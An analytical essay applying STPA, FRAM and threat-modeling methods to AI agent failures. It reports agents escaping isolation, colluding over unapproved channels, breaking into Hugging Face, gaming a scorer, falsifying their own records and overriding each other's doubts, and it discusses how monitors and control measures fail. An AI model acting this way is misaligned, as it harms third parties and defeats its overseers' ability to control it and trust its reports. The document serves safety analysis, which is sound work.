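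STPA is particularly useful when no agent has made an error. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a retailer's forecasting agent correctly notices a craze for old game consoles and predicts that demand will rise by 300%. The inventory agent orders huge quantities, assuming prices will stay the same. Meanwhile, the pricing agent raises prices by 250%, and customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive. An FMEA analyst would find no failed part to list, and a threat modeler would find no false message. The control structure used in STPA shows two controllers acting on the same stock with no connection between them, and the obvious fix is to make one wait for the other.

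The diagram can't show whether agents will use their connections. Cemri and colleagues describe a supervising agent that told another to log in to a phone app with an email address. The second agent had read in the documentation that the username should be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and never reported the problem, so the login failed. An analyst who saw an arrow from the second agent back to its supervisor might have concluded that the second agent would report such problems.

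A shared blind spot is also easy to miss in STPA. The diagram shows the forecasting agent and its reviewer as separate boxes but doesn't show that both run on the same model. A good analyst could still find the blind spot by asking why the reviewer might approve a wrong forecast. Engineers who use fault trees, an older method, routinely look for one cause behind several failures, so that method may be better at leading analysts to check for a shared blind spot.

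### Agents that recruit other agents

All of this assumes that the analyst can draw the control structure. That is realistic for four agents with fixed jobs, but much less so for what Reid and colleagues call a distributed task force, in which departments deploy their own agents and these discover and negotiate with each other as needed. *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, a draft for OWASP, also warns that agents can connect to new tools and other agents while running, forming relationships "the designers never mapped" (Henderson and Nagpal, 2025). Honest mistakes can spread through these links, but agents have also coordinated toward a goal nobody approved, as OpenAI's test agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

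An analyst can treat recruitment as a command and apply STPA's four categories to it. For example, an agent could hand payroll data to an unvetted helper, start a helper before checking the figures it will use, or leave one running after the task has ended. From these cases, an engineer could derive a list of approved helpers, a limit on how many agents may exist at once, and a rule that helpers stop when their recruiter does. But the analyst still can't tell which two helpers will give conflicting commands, because neither exists yet.

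This problem affects checks on results less, because they don't require knowing which agents did the work. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) proposes checking the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the joint result, and says the findings from these checks must reach someone who can act on them. At the manufacturer, a person who had to approve any purchase above a set amount would have seen the order for 105,000 units, no matter how many agents had helped write it.

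### Cascades in the security frameworks

Security organizations have added cascades to their threat lists, but it is unclear whether an engineer using those lists would think of a cascade that starts by accident.

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, introduces MAESTRO, a threat modeling framework for agents. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the "agent ecosystem," where agents meet users and each other. The analyst lists threats within each layer, then threats that cross layers. Huang criticizes STRIDE for not explicitly considering how agents interact, and mentions that agents competing for resources could inadvertently cause harm.

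The threats themselves reflect little of that concern. The only entry for a cascade describes an agent whose goals have become misaligned and affect other agents, and it gives data poisoning as an example of a cause. In the scenarios for groups of agents, an attacker injects false data into their messages, takes over a supervising agent or creates fake identities. Two of the recommended defenses for agents that work together, secure communication and mutual authentication, would have let the wrong forecast through. The third, input validation, might have stopped it if someone had made it check for implausible quantities as well as malicious text.

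A later guide to the framework, MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, is better on this point. It includes 15 threats from OWASP's April 2025 work, one of which, "cascading hallucinations", doesn't require an attacker. This threat covers any agent whose false outputs spread through the system, and its warning signs are an unpredictable model and a lack of output validation. The framework's new version, Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), seems to shift the emphasis back to attacks. Its announcement describes compromised agents as "embedded insider threats".

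OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025 with contributions from more than 100 people, lists "cascading failures" as its eighth entry (OWASP, 2025). The September draft by Henderson and Nagpal defines a cascading failure as a single error that spreads from agent to agent and causes wider harm. The error can be a hallucination or the work of an attacker. According to the security company Adversa AI, the published text concerns how faults spread "rather than their origin".

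The definition covers accidents, and so does one of the draft's short examples, in which a planning agent hallucinates that the finance department has approved mass refunds and another agent pays out thousands of them. An engineer who read this example would know to check for a real approval before any refund goes out. But the draft's five longer scenarios, set in places such as a trading firm and a hospital, all begin with an attacker. In the first, someone hides instructions in a financial news feed, and the resulting false picture of the market leads other agents to raise their limits and trade. An engineer who learned about cascades mainly from these scenarios might filter the news feed but still let agents act on each other's accidental errors.

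OWASP's launch announcement also cites the Replit deletion under "rogue agents", next to misalignment and concealment. An engineer who follows that label will look for a fault in the model and may overlook the shared database.

Most of the draft's defenses work regardless of how the error began. Henderson and Nagpal recommend checking each agent's output before another uses it, limiting the rate of actions, and halting automatically when activity spikes. Any of these could have contained the wrong forecast. Their advice for critical decisions is weaker because they call for a second agent to verify each action but don't say it should run on a different model. They write that this prevents single points of failure, but a model that both agents run on would still be a single point of failure.

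## OpenAI's test agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is a case of emergent misbehavior, which is harmful conduct that nobody instructed and that arises from the interaction of agents and their setting. No outsider had attacked or misled the agents. It wasn't an error cascade either, because many of them recognized that the intrusion was outside their task and went ahead anyway.

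### Agents that were supposed to work alone

The test used ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one particular weakness and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. A program called the scorer marks the result. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and described the environment as "highly isolated" in its first statement (OpenAI, 2026). It had left off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking because it wanted to measure their full hacking ability.

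METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of the evaluation organization's staff and one from the safety group Redwood Research, reconstructs what followed. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found an unapproved way to exchange messages. In five days they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, assigned each other tasks, and agreed on signals to wait or stop. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

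The agents seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read in ExploitGym's paper that the scorer also checks whether an agent used the intended weakness, and they expected to fail that check. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how the check worked. METR had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted task solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check for the intended weakness, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

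The percentages are rough because METR's team had six days at OpenAI to review more than a thousand very long transcripts and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had carried out about 5% of the activity. OpenAI chose the dates the team could examine and could redact anything that wasn't already public. Some readers on the forum LessWrong argued that *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* should not be called independent. METR stands by its conclusions, and OpenAI's own account also describes agents trying to satisfy a scorer they had misunderstood.

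### Impossible tasks and agents that didn't give up

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns behind the behavior. The agents cheated to raise their scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. Training had reinforced some of the cheating before the test began.

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from those 198. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, estimates that this kind of coordination was about 47 times as likely on a never-solved task as on a solved one, which follows from OpenAI's figures:

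(93 ÷ 198) / (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Bouke also models what happens when an agent keeps trying. At each attempt, the agent may succeed in doing something outside its permitted scope (with chance e), stop and report that it can't do the task (g), or have a monitor end its run (d). If the task is impossible and these chances stay constant, the chance that the agent eventually gets out is:

e / (e + g + d)

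Suppose e, the chance that a single attempt gets the agent out, is 0.1%. If the agent never gives up and no monitor can end its run, it will eventually get out. If it has a 1% chance of giving up at each attempt, its chance of ever getting out falls to about 9%. Adding a monitor with a 1% chance of ending the run at each attempt lowers that to about 5%. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, and the company's monitors weren't running on these tests.

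Agents also overcame each other's doubts. One paused after reasoning that it had no authorization to touch Hugging Face. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent took as authorization to continue. Some agents refused to take part, and one successfully objected to a plan to email a dataset's owner asking for access. But more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack picked up soon joined it.

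### A threat model with the attacker outside

Suppose a security engineer had modeled the threats to this evaluation in advance and, as usual, had assumed that the attacker was outside. The assets would be an unreleased model, the answers and the test results, and the threats would be that someone could copy the model, leak the answers or alter the results. The defenses against all three keep people out, so they would not protect outside systems from the evaluation itself.

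OpenAI used sandboxes because code written by a model can do damage, and it had tested them. Under STRIDE, an agent escaping its sandbox is elevation of privilege, and a competent modeler who treated the agent as untrusted would have listed that threat. But the obvious defense is a sandbox, and OpenAI already had one, so the modeler could easily have marked the threat as dealt with.

To Hugging Face's engineers, by contrast, the agents were ordinary outside attackers. Cyber Daily quotes the company as saying the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. A threat model of Hugging Face would have covered the attack even if nobody knew who had sent the agents or why.

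### What STPA would have found in the test

An STPA analyst would start by listing the losses, which for any test of hacking ability should include harm to third parties. The corresponding hazard is that an agent under test can act on systems outside the test. The analyst can't dismiss this hazard just because the test runs in a sandbox, since STPA assumes that safeguards may fail. The analyst therefore has to find out how the people running the test would know if the sandbox had failed.

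OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but used them on other work. The company estimates that its monitoring system, as it stood in August, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, though by August staff knew what to look for. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the agents, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an intrusion. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach a week after it happened.

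Some earlier feedback never reached the people who needed it. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff made repairs and the evaluations resumed, but the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

The table applies STPA's four categories to the staff's commands to start and stop a test.

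| Type | Unsafe control action | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Staff do not stop the test after agents reach outside systems | The agents worked on the attack for days before OpenAI began stopping runs |
| Given | Staff start a hacking test, with safeguards off, when agents are able to get out | OpenAI believed that the agents were isolated |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Staff restart tests after a security problem before they understand its cause | Tests resumed after the outage in early July |
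| Stopped too soon or lasting too long | Staff let an agent keep working on a task that it cannot solve | Some agents kept looking for ways to satisfy the scorer days after finding the correct flag |

The last row was empty for the calendar agent, but it applies here because a test run has a duration. Filling it in leads the analyst to the impossible tasks. Anyone who fills in the table today knows how the test ended, but an analyst would have listed the "start" and "stop" commands without knowing that.

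### Imagining that the agents would cooperate

None of those entries mentions agents working together. A control structure for the test would show staff directing each agent separately, with no arrow between agents, because the design didn't allow them to communicate. To identify this risk, the analyst would have had to consider that the agents might communicate anyway.

Even without cooperation, the number of agents matters. If each of 10,000 agents independently has a 0.01% chance of getting out, the chance that at least one does is:

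1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

When agents share what they find, one agent's success can help all the others. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. In some experiments, agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Cooperation also makes monitoring harder. A reader in the LessWrong discussion worried that no single transcript may show that agents are coordinating, so a monitor that reads transcripts one at a time could miss it.

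STPA comes closest to this danger in its loss scenarios, where an agent might fail to carry out a correct command because it is taking instructions from someone else, as happened with the agent that obeyed "GO". Few analysts would probably have imagined hundreds of agents doing this. One of METR's investigators wrote about the incident in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence. A reader on LessWrong had expected AI systems to pursue arbitrary goals ruthlessly, but had not expected some agents to recruit others to sacrifice their own runs.

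By July, however, an analyst at OpenAI wouldn't have needed much imagination to notice the missing arrow, because the team that saw the message board in May had already observed it. Someone only had to tell whoever decided whether the tests should run.

### OpenAI's changes and California's lawsuit

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it meant to release. It also announced changes that address much of what the STPA table shows:

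- Monitors must read the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it trains or takes a test with tools.
- After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
- Clearer rules cover when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.
- Training gives agents credit for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and teaches them to distrust unauthorized instructions.

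The company is also strengthening its sandboxes and further restricting internet access. A better sandbox makes any one agent less likely to escape, while the training is meant to make agents less likely to try.

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, arguing that the company is a public nuisance under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him calling the attack one of "80 known incidents" and the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

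*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. He has a strong case that OpenAI could have foreseen an agent escaping unnoticed, since an analyst could have predicted that from the design alone. It is harder to argue that the design should have led anyone to expect hundreds of agents to cooperate, although the observation in May supports that claim too.

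### The agent as an insider threat

Another approach is to count the agent itself as a possible attacker. Shah and Flynn explain that Google DeepMind treats untrusted agents as potential insider threats, like a rogue employee who already has access to the office. Other AI systems review the agents' reasoning and actions and can block harmful actions.

This assumption would have reversed the threat model of OpenAI's test. Defenses against outsiders don't stop an agent that, like an employee, is already inside, so the engineer has to ask what the agent could reach and who would notice. The engineer would also trust an agent's records less. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied were clearly interested in altering the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. The falsifications it found were all small tests, but someone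 who thought of the agents as eager and honest might never have checked the records.

But comparing an agent to a rogue employee is misleading when overeagerness causes the incident. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*, DeepMind's plan assumes for security purposes that an agent might try to evade oversight, exfiltrate a model or set up an unauthorized deployment. A team preparing for such sabotage could easily overlook an agent that is only trying to score higher, as well as the impossible tasks that kept OpenAI's agents searching.

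OpenAI's models were also much easier to influence than a rogue employee, whose intentions won't change with new instructions. In later tests, the models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT. A saboteur would ignore permission to give up, but it may be enough for an overeager agent, the kind behind many of the events DeepMind flagged.

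Oversight can also fail when the supervisor is an AI system. The computer scientist Dawn Song, quoted by Axios, warns that this happens if the monitor protects the agent it monitors. METR saw a mild form of this when GPT-5.6 Sol, reading the transcripts, often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically. METR didn't catch the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

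### Whether an adversary needs hostile intent

These disagreements partly depend on what counts as an adversary. The word usually means someone who wants to do harm, and by that definition OpenAI's test probably didn't contain one. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. METR's team looked at why agents wanted to falsify their records, and the reasoning it saw was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. California's complaint nevertheless accuses OpenAI's models of "malicious and unauthorized behavior".

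On a broader definition, an adversary is any process that searches for ways around a constraint. Bouke's analysis is close to this, because it counts any action directed at a resource outside the permitted set as an out-of-scope attempt "regardless of intent". It then splits the chance of getting out into two factors:

e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent makes such an attempt, and b is the chance that its environment lets the attempt succeed. Halving either one halves e, whatever the agent's motive. In 20 of the 22 incidents Bouke audited, the environment let something through. That figure is weak evidence of how often barriers hold, since blocked attempts are much less likely to be reported publicly.

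The best reason to adopt the broader definition is that the usual safety calculations don't hold for an agent that searches for a way past barriers. Suppose a system has three barriers, and each fails at random once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion uses. But an agent that is looking for a way out can keep testing the first barrier until it finds a gap, then start on the second. The one-in-a-billion figure doesn't apply to that agent, even if it is only trying to get a better score. In an older example from OpenAI, a program with no hostile intent learned to play a boat-racing game by repeatedly collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course, which made its score useless as a measure of racing.

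The definition also sensibly separates some of the earlier cases. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had gone looking for a token, so it counts as an adversary. The calendar agent that told Bob about a medical appointment doesn't, since it wasn't trying to get around any restriction. A stronger barrier against searching wouldn't have prevented that disclosure.

Intent still matters for predicting what an agent will do next. A hostile agent may behave well while it is watched and wait for a better moment, whereas many of OpenAI's agents wrote explicitly that they were going out of scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to find out which "motives" drove such behavior and how training and deployment produced them. An engineer who defines an adversary only by what it does has less reason to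 investigate motives, and may keep strengthening the sandbox while leaving the impossible tasks in the test.

The broader definition is better for finding harms in advance, because an analyst can't know the motives of a model that nobody has run yet, and the barriers have to hold whatever those motives are. After an incident, the developer needs to know the motive, because a model that was trying to score well would need different training from one that was trying to harm Hugging Face.

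## Three accident-analysis methods applied to a coding agent inside an AI company

AI companies also use agents in everyday work, mainly to write code, some of which may belong to the systems that train and test AI models. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham, Walpole and Kryś look for ways a company could lose control of such an agent. They published the analysis in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, and were not explaining a particular accident. Unlike the cases of the Replit deletion and the calendar agent's medical leak, their analysis therefore shows what analysts write down without hindsight.

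Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably restrict, check, undo or stop an agent's changes to the company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm. This could happen because the agent evades its monitors, or because it writes more code than anyone has time to read.

Carlucci and colleagues analyzed an imaginary company meant to represent a typical AI developer. They based it on the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, those companies' reports on their models, and laws such as California's SB 53, which requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks. They assumed that the company already has reasonable safeguards: limits on what agents can reach, automated monitoring, human review of code, and a way for staff to report problems. They then looked for what could still go wrong.

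### Why they set aside the older methods

To put a number on a risk, an analyst breaks a scenario into steps, estimates the probability of each, and combines the estimates. SaferAI, the organization where Kryś works, has done this for cyberattacks that use AI. It took the steps from a public catalog of attackers' techniques and based its estimates on decades of records. For loss of control, there is no agreed list of steps, and no catastrophic case has occurred from which to calculate a rate. Tests of what a model is inclined to do are also too immature to supply the missing numbers.

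Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees and FMEA because both focus on parts that fail, while a gradual loss of control may have no clear starting event and may come from how working parts interact.

An FMEA analyst can record serious AI risks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a sample entry for the training meant to align a model. The failure is that the model only appears to be aligned, the cause is that training rewarded answers that fooled human reviewers, and the effect is that the model takes harmful actions to achieve its goals. But suppose every component works and the agent writes three times as much code as last year for the same number of reviewers. A resourceful analyst could enter "reviewer misses a flaw" with overwork as the cause, but the procedure doesn't include a step for comparing the amount of code with the number of reviewers.

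They set aside HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry for studying how a process could deviate from its design, partly because it doesn't account for adversaries, although FRAM, which they kept, doesn't account for them either.

### STECA: looking for gaps in the published rules

STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) is a method for looking for hazards before a detailed design exists. Conventional hazard analysis works best late in development, when changing the design is expensive. *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (Fleming, 2015), a doctoral thesis supervised by Leveson, introduced the technique for aerospace and demonstrated it on a US Federal Aviation Administration plan. Fleming's paper from the same year, *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development*, gives another aim, to bring out unwritten assumptions.

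The analyst starts from a concept of operations, a document that describes in general terms who will direct what and the information they will get back, and turns it into a control structure. The analyst then checks whether every command has someone to give it and feedback to guide it, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether controllers can coordinate with each other.

AI companies don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public documents and analyzed it twice. The first time, they used only company publications and laws in force. Where these didn't say who gives a command or what feedback they receive, the researchers recorded a gap instead of guessing. The second time, they compared the requirements they had derived with outside evidence such as research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each as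 met, violated or unknown. They argue that a company should disclose enough to settle every "unknown".

The resulting model has 15 controllers and 21 control relationships, and the first pass produced about 50 items. The public documents are fairly detailed about monitoring and enforcement but much thinner on who sets the rules. They name nobody to carry out these four tasks:

- decide what the agent may have access to as its work expands
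- assess catastrophic risk from internal use and summarize it every quarter
- pause or restrict a model when confidence in it falls
- report safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires the quarterly summaries and the incident reports, so outsiders might expect to be able to check who is responsible for those.

The technical safeguards have a similar gap. The documents describe software that blocks commands or limits what an agent can reach, but they don't say who writes and updates its rules. Reviewers might accept twenty small exceptions, each sensible, without anyone being responsible for checking their combined effect.

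The documents also seem to make it easier to expand a model's use than to reduce it. A senior safety officer can let staff use a new model before its audit is complete, but Carlucci and colleagues found no named person with matching power to cut back its use. They probably overstate the contrast, because their own table has the same officer deciding whether to "authorise or restrict" deployment. The narrower gap is that the documents don't specify who withdraws a model already in use when people begin to doubt it.

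Carlucci and colleagues stress that a company may have assigned these tasks internally without saying so publicly. But part of the problem seems to have been real at OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack, the company announced clearer rules on stopping and restarting runs, which suggests that staff had not always been sure who could do so. Those runs were tests, however, not everyday coding work.

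### STPA: a stop command that arrives too late

For STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew a much simpler control structure with three controllers. A software engineer directs the agent, a safety and security team oversees it and can stop it, and the agent changes the company's code.

They listed six losses, all to the developer: intellectual property, adherence to its own ethical and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over its systems. They left harm to society for a separate, higher-level analysis to give this one a clear boundary. As a result, harm to another company, such as Hugging Face, counts only if the developer loses money or reputation, or is sued. A company that copied this list could analyze its agents thoroughly without considering harm to anyone else.

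Two of the eight hazards are especially relevant to the stop command: the safeguards don't match what the model can do, and the agent works faster than people can detect a problem and intervene. The safety team's command can contribute to these hazards if the team doesn't stop an agent that is producing harmful output, stops one that is working normally, or stops a harmful one only after the damage is done.

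The paper gives two main explanations for the late command. The team may see the problem at once but have to follow a decision procedure that takes longer than the agent needs to finish, or the warning may wait in a queue before it reaches the team. No part has broken in either case. The company could let the person on duty stop the agent first and justify it afterward. Carlucci and colleagues also propose that the system detect when oversight is falling behind, then slow the agent or hold back its output until people catch up.

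Stopping an agent faster can also do harm. In one of the paper's scenarios, the stop command interrupts an operation after it has destroyed something but before it has built the replacement. For example, an agent replacing a database table might have deleted the old one but not yet written the new one. In another scenario, a false alarm leads people to distrust the next, justified stop command. A team that thinks of the stop button only as a safeguard would probably miss both risks.

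A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked. Another instance of the model then grouped them into the 35 types in the paper's table. Several types concern people who gradually stop paying attention because the agent has done well or earlier warnings were false alarms.

### How FRAM works

An analyst using STPA looks for commands that could do harm, while one using FRAM looks at how people normally get work done, including when nothing goes wrong. Hollnagel (2018), who invented FRAM, argues in his guide *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* that success and failure come about in much the same way. Instructions never cover every situation, and people rarely have all the time and information they would like, so they adjust. Their adjustments are approximate but nearly always good enough. Occasionally, several small adjustments coincide and reinforce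 each other, and the results are far out of proportion to any of them. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, by analogy with small, well-timed pushes that set a large structure swinging.

The analysis has four steps:

1. List the activities that the work requires, which FRAM calls functions. Describe each by up to six aspects: the input that starts it, its output, the conditions that must hold beforehand, the resources it needs, whatever controls it (such as instructions), and its timing.
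2. Describe how the output of each activity normally varies. It may be late, for example, or less precise than the next activity needs.
3. Follow the connections between activities and look for variations that could reinforce each other.
4. Decide how to monitor the variation, and how to reduce it where it could do harm.

Two activities are connected when the output of one is an aspect of another. ICAO's *FRAM* (2024), guidance from the United Nations aviation agency, illustrates this with making coffee. Someone has to put the filter in place before adding the coffee, and a badly placed filter may fall when the water goes in. Most people glance at the filter and straighten it, but someone in a hurry might skip the glance and pour too fast. None of these variations would make a mess alone, but together they spill coffee grounds all over the counter.

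The analyst keeps the model to a manageable size by treating some activities as a constant background. One of Hollnagel's examples is a set of instructions, which may be wrong but doesn't change during a single task. Over a longer period somebody revises the instructions, so an analyst studying that period has to treat writing and maintaining them as an activity that can vary.

### From ordinary adjustments to harm

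Carlucci and colleagues divided the work around the coding agent into six activities.

| Activity | How it normally varies |
|---|---|
| A developer gives the agent a task and submits the result | The request may be precise or vague, and the developer may approve the agent's steps without reading them |
| The agent writes and runs code | The code may be correct or subtly wrong, and the agent may explain a mistake as a sensible choice |
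| Reviewers and automated tests decide whether to accept the code | Human review may be careful or hasty |
| Monitors check the agent's work | A warning may be wrong, or may come after the company has accepted the code |
| Technical staff provide computers and network access | Treated as constant |
| Managers and safety staff set rules and permissions | Treated as constant during one task, but variable over months |

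The last activity controls the first four, because managers and safety staff decide what the agent may do, how strict the review is and when a monitor raises an alarm. Carlucci and colleagues looked at what happens when this activity changes over weeks and months, and called the resulting pattern correlated control drift. It could lead to harm like this:

1. Developers complain that the agent's restrictions slow them down. Managers grant exceptions, and nobody withdraws the old ones.
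2. Safety staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem.
3. Developers use the agent more, but the company doesn't add reviewers, so each change gets less attention.
4. The company upgrades the model but leaves the agent's standing instructions as they were.
5. The agent wrongly decides that a security check is redundant and removes it, with a plausible explanation. A year earlier, the old restrictions, an alarm or a reviewer with more time would probably have prevented this. Now the change goes through.

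Each adjustment had a good reason, and the agent in this example was trying to help. The safeguards weakened together because the people responsible for them faced the same pressures to work faster, reduce false alarms, and trust an agent that had caused no trouble so far.

Some invented figures show how a small change in each safeguard adds up. Suppose that restrictions, review and monitoring each miss 10% of dangerous changes, independently of one another. The share that gets past all three is:

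0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

If each one slips until it misses 20%, the share becomes:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 8 in 1,000

Someone checking a single safeguard would find that it misses twice as many dangerous changes as before, but eight times as many now get past all three. If the agent also writes three times as much code, with the same share of dangerous changes, 24 times as many get through.

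An engineer could have reached part of this finding through the usual search for shared causes in a fault tree, because the same group of people sets the rules for every safeguard. But the engineer would have had to count a slow, well-justified loosening of those rules as a failure.

### The other three patterns

A model upgrade can suddenly leave a company's safeguards out of date. The monitors and review rules were designed around the old model's behavior and abilities, and the new model may make different mistakes or be able to do more. Staff may start using it before anyone has updated the monitors or finished testing the model itself. An engineer could prevent this by blocking the upgrade until someone has tested the safeguards against the new model.

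Another pattern develops as the agent's own work becomes the standard for judging it. The agent reads the company's codebase before writing new code, which the company then adds to the codebase. After some months, many of the tests, documents and examples that define normal code come from the agent. If the agent regularly leaves out a precaution, its tests may not check for it either, and a reviewer who compares new code with old will see nothing unusual.

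The last pattern is that reviewers who read the agent's explanation before its code tend to check whether the code does what the agent intended, instead of judging it independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects careful reviewers as well as rushed ones. They have no measurements, but a company could test the claim by planting flaws in the code, withholding the explanation from half its reviewers, and comparing how many flaws each half finds.

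The STPA analysis might have found this last pattern too if its control structure had been more complete. The table of commands includes the engineer stopping the agent, instructing it and changing its permissions. It omits approving the agent's code, even though one of the eight hazards is the company accepting code without effective independent checks. An analyst who had listed "approve" would have had to consider why someone might approve dangerous code, and a persuasive explanation is an obvious reason. Some of the difference between the STPA and FRAM findings therefore comes from what the researchers put in their diagrams.

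They also discarded two FRAM patterns. One was a way for information to leak, which proved unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other turned out to be ordinary software quality management.

### What an attacker-first analysis could have found

A threat modeler could have reached several of these findings, especially by treating the agent as a possible insider threat. Excess permissions are a standard concern. Anyone who imagines a hijacked agent stealing data would also ask how quickly staff could stop it, which leads to the slow decision procedure and the delayed warning. The reviewer's problem is just as easy to find, since an attacker who wants a company to accept bad code would supply a convincing explanation.

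The agent's influence on its own standards would probably appear as tampering, where the agent weakens a test so that its later code passes. The obvious defense is to stop agents from changing the tests used to judge their work. This would also limit accidental weakening of tests, but ordinary code would still shape what reviewers consider normal.

Whether a threat modeler notices the upgrade problem depends on what the team counts as a change to the system. An upgrade changes only the model inside one of the boxes in the team's diagram. The diagram still matches the code, so the team could pass Shostack's final check and miss the problem.

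Gradual drift is the hardest finding to reach by starting from an attacker, because a threat model usually describes a system as designed, with every safeguard at full strength. A red team that attacked the company every few months might notice that the attacks were getting easier, but it would probably report each loosened rule separately and overlook the pressure that had loosened them all. A task can also lack an owner without any attacker being involved, but a security team that rehearsed its response to a break-in would soon find out if nobody knew who could shut a model down.

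Thinking about attackers might have helped the analysis cover cooperation between agents, because a threat modeler worried about insiders would have had a reason to consider accomplices. Carlucci and colleagues' concept of operations includes, among the risks that developers already recognize, models finding unmonitored channels and communicating to get around restrictions. But their STPA diagram has only one agent, and none of the FRAM patterns involves agents communicating with each other. A month later, OpenAI's test agents cooperated with each other.

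### How much the findings can support

Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same documents would draw the boundaries differently and list different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which make an analyst's judgments visible so that others can challenge them. Language models suggested STPA scenarios, FRAM patterns and connections between activities, and these suggestions may have influenced what the researchers considered. The researchers describe the results as candidates for a company to check against its own practice.

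They also decline to rank the findings by likelihood or severity, because that would require records of how often each problem occurs and what it leads to. Without those records, a ranking would look more precise than it was. The decision is sensible, but a company with limited staff can't tell from the paper whether to fix the late stop command or the forgotten exceptions first.

The lack of operational data affects the FRAM results most. FRAM is meant for studying work as people actually do it, which often differs from work as managers imagine it. ICAO considers the method better suited to systems already in operation and says it requires detailed information about them. Carlucci and colleagues had only public descriptions of how the work is supposed to go. Their account of drift is plausible, but they haven't shown that it is happening at any AI company. To find out, they propose that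 companies track figures such as the number and age of exceptions, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the time between an alert and a response. Because some of these figures could help an attacker, they suggest that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

FRAM also rests on two assumptions that may not hold for agents. Analysts normally treat technology as stable and people as variable. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop this first assumption because a coding agent's output varies as much as a person's and the agent works at machine speed. They kept the second, that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so the four patterns don't cover an agent that deliberately works against the safeguards.

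The paper concludes that all three methods produced findings that analyzing the model alone would have missed. This is true almost by definition, since testing a model doesn't reveal who approves its code or who may shut it down. The paper doesn't test whether the methods find more than experienced engineers would without them, which would be more informative.

### The December 2025 study

An earlier study, *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), lists reasons why people directing a system that contains AI might lose control of it. They may respond to the AI too slowly, or have an outdated idea of what it can do, particularly after an update. They may also relax the safeguards after a period without accidents, even though they have only been lucky. These reasons closely match the late stop command, the upgrade problem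 and the drift that Carlucci and colleagues describe.

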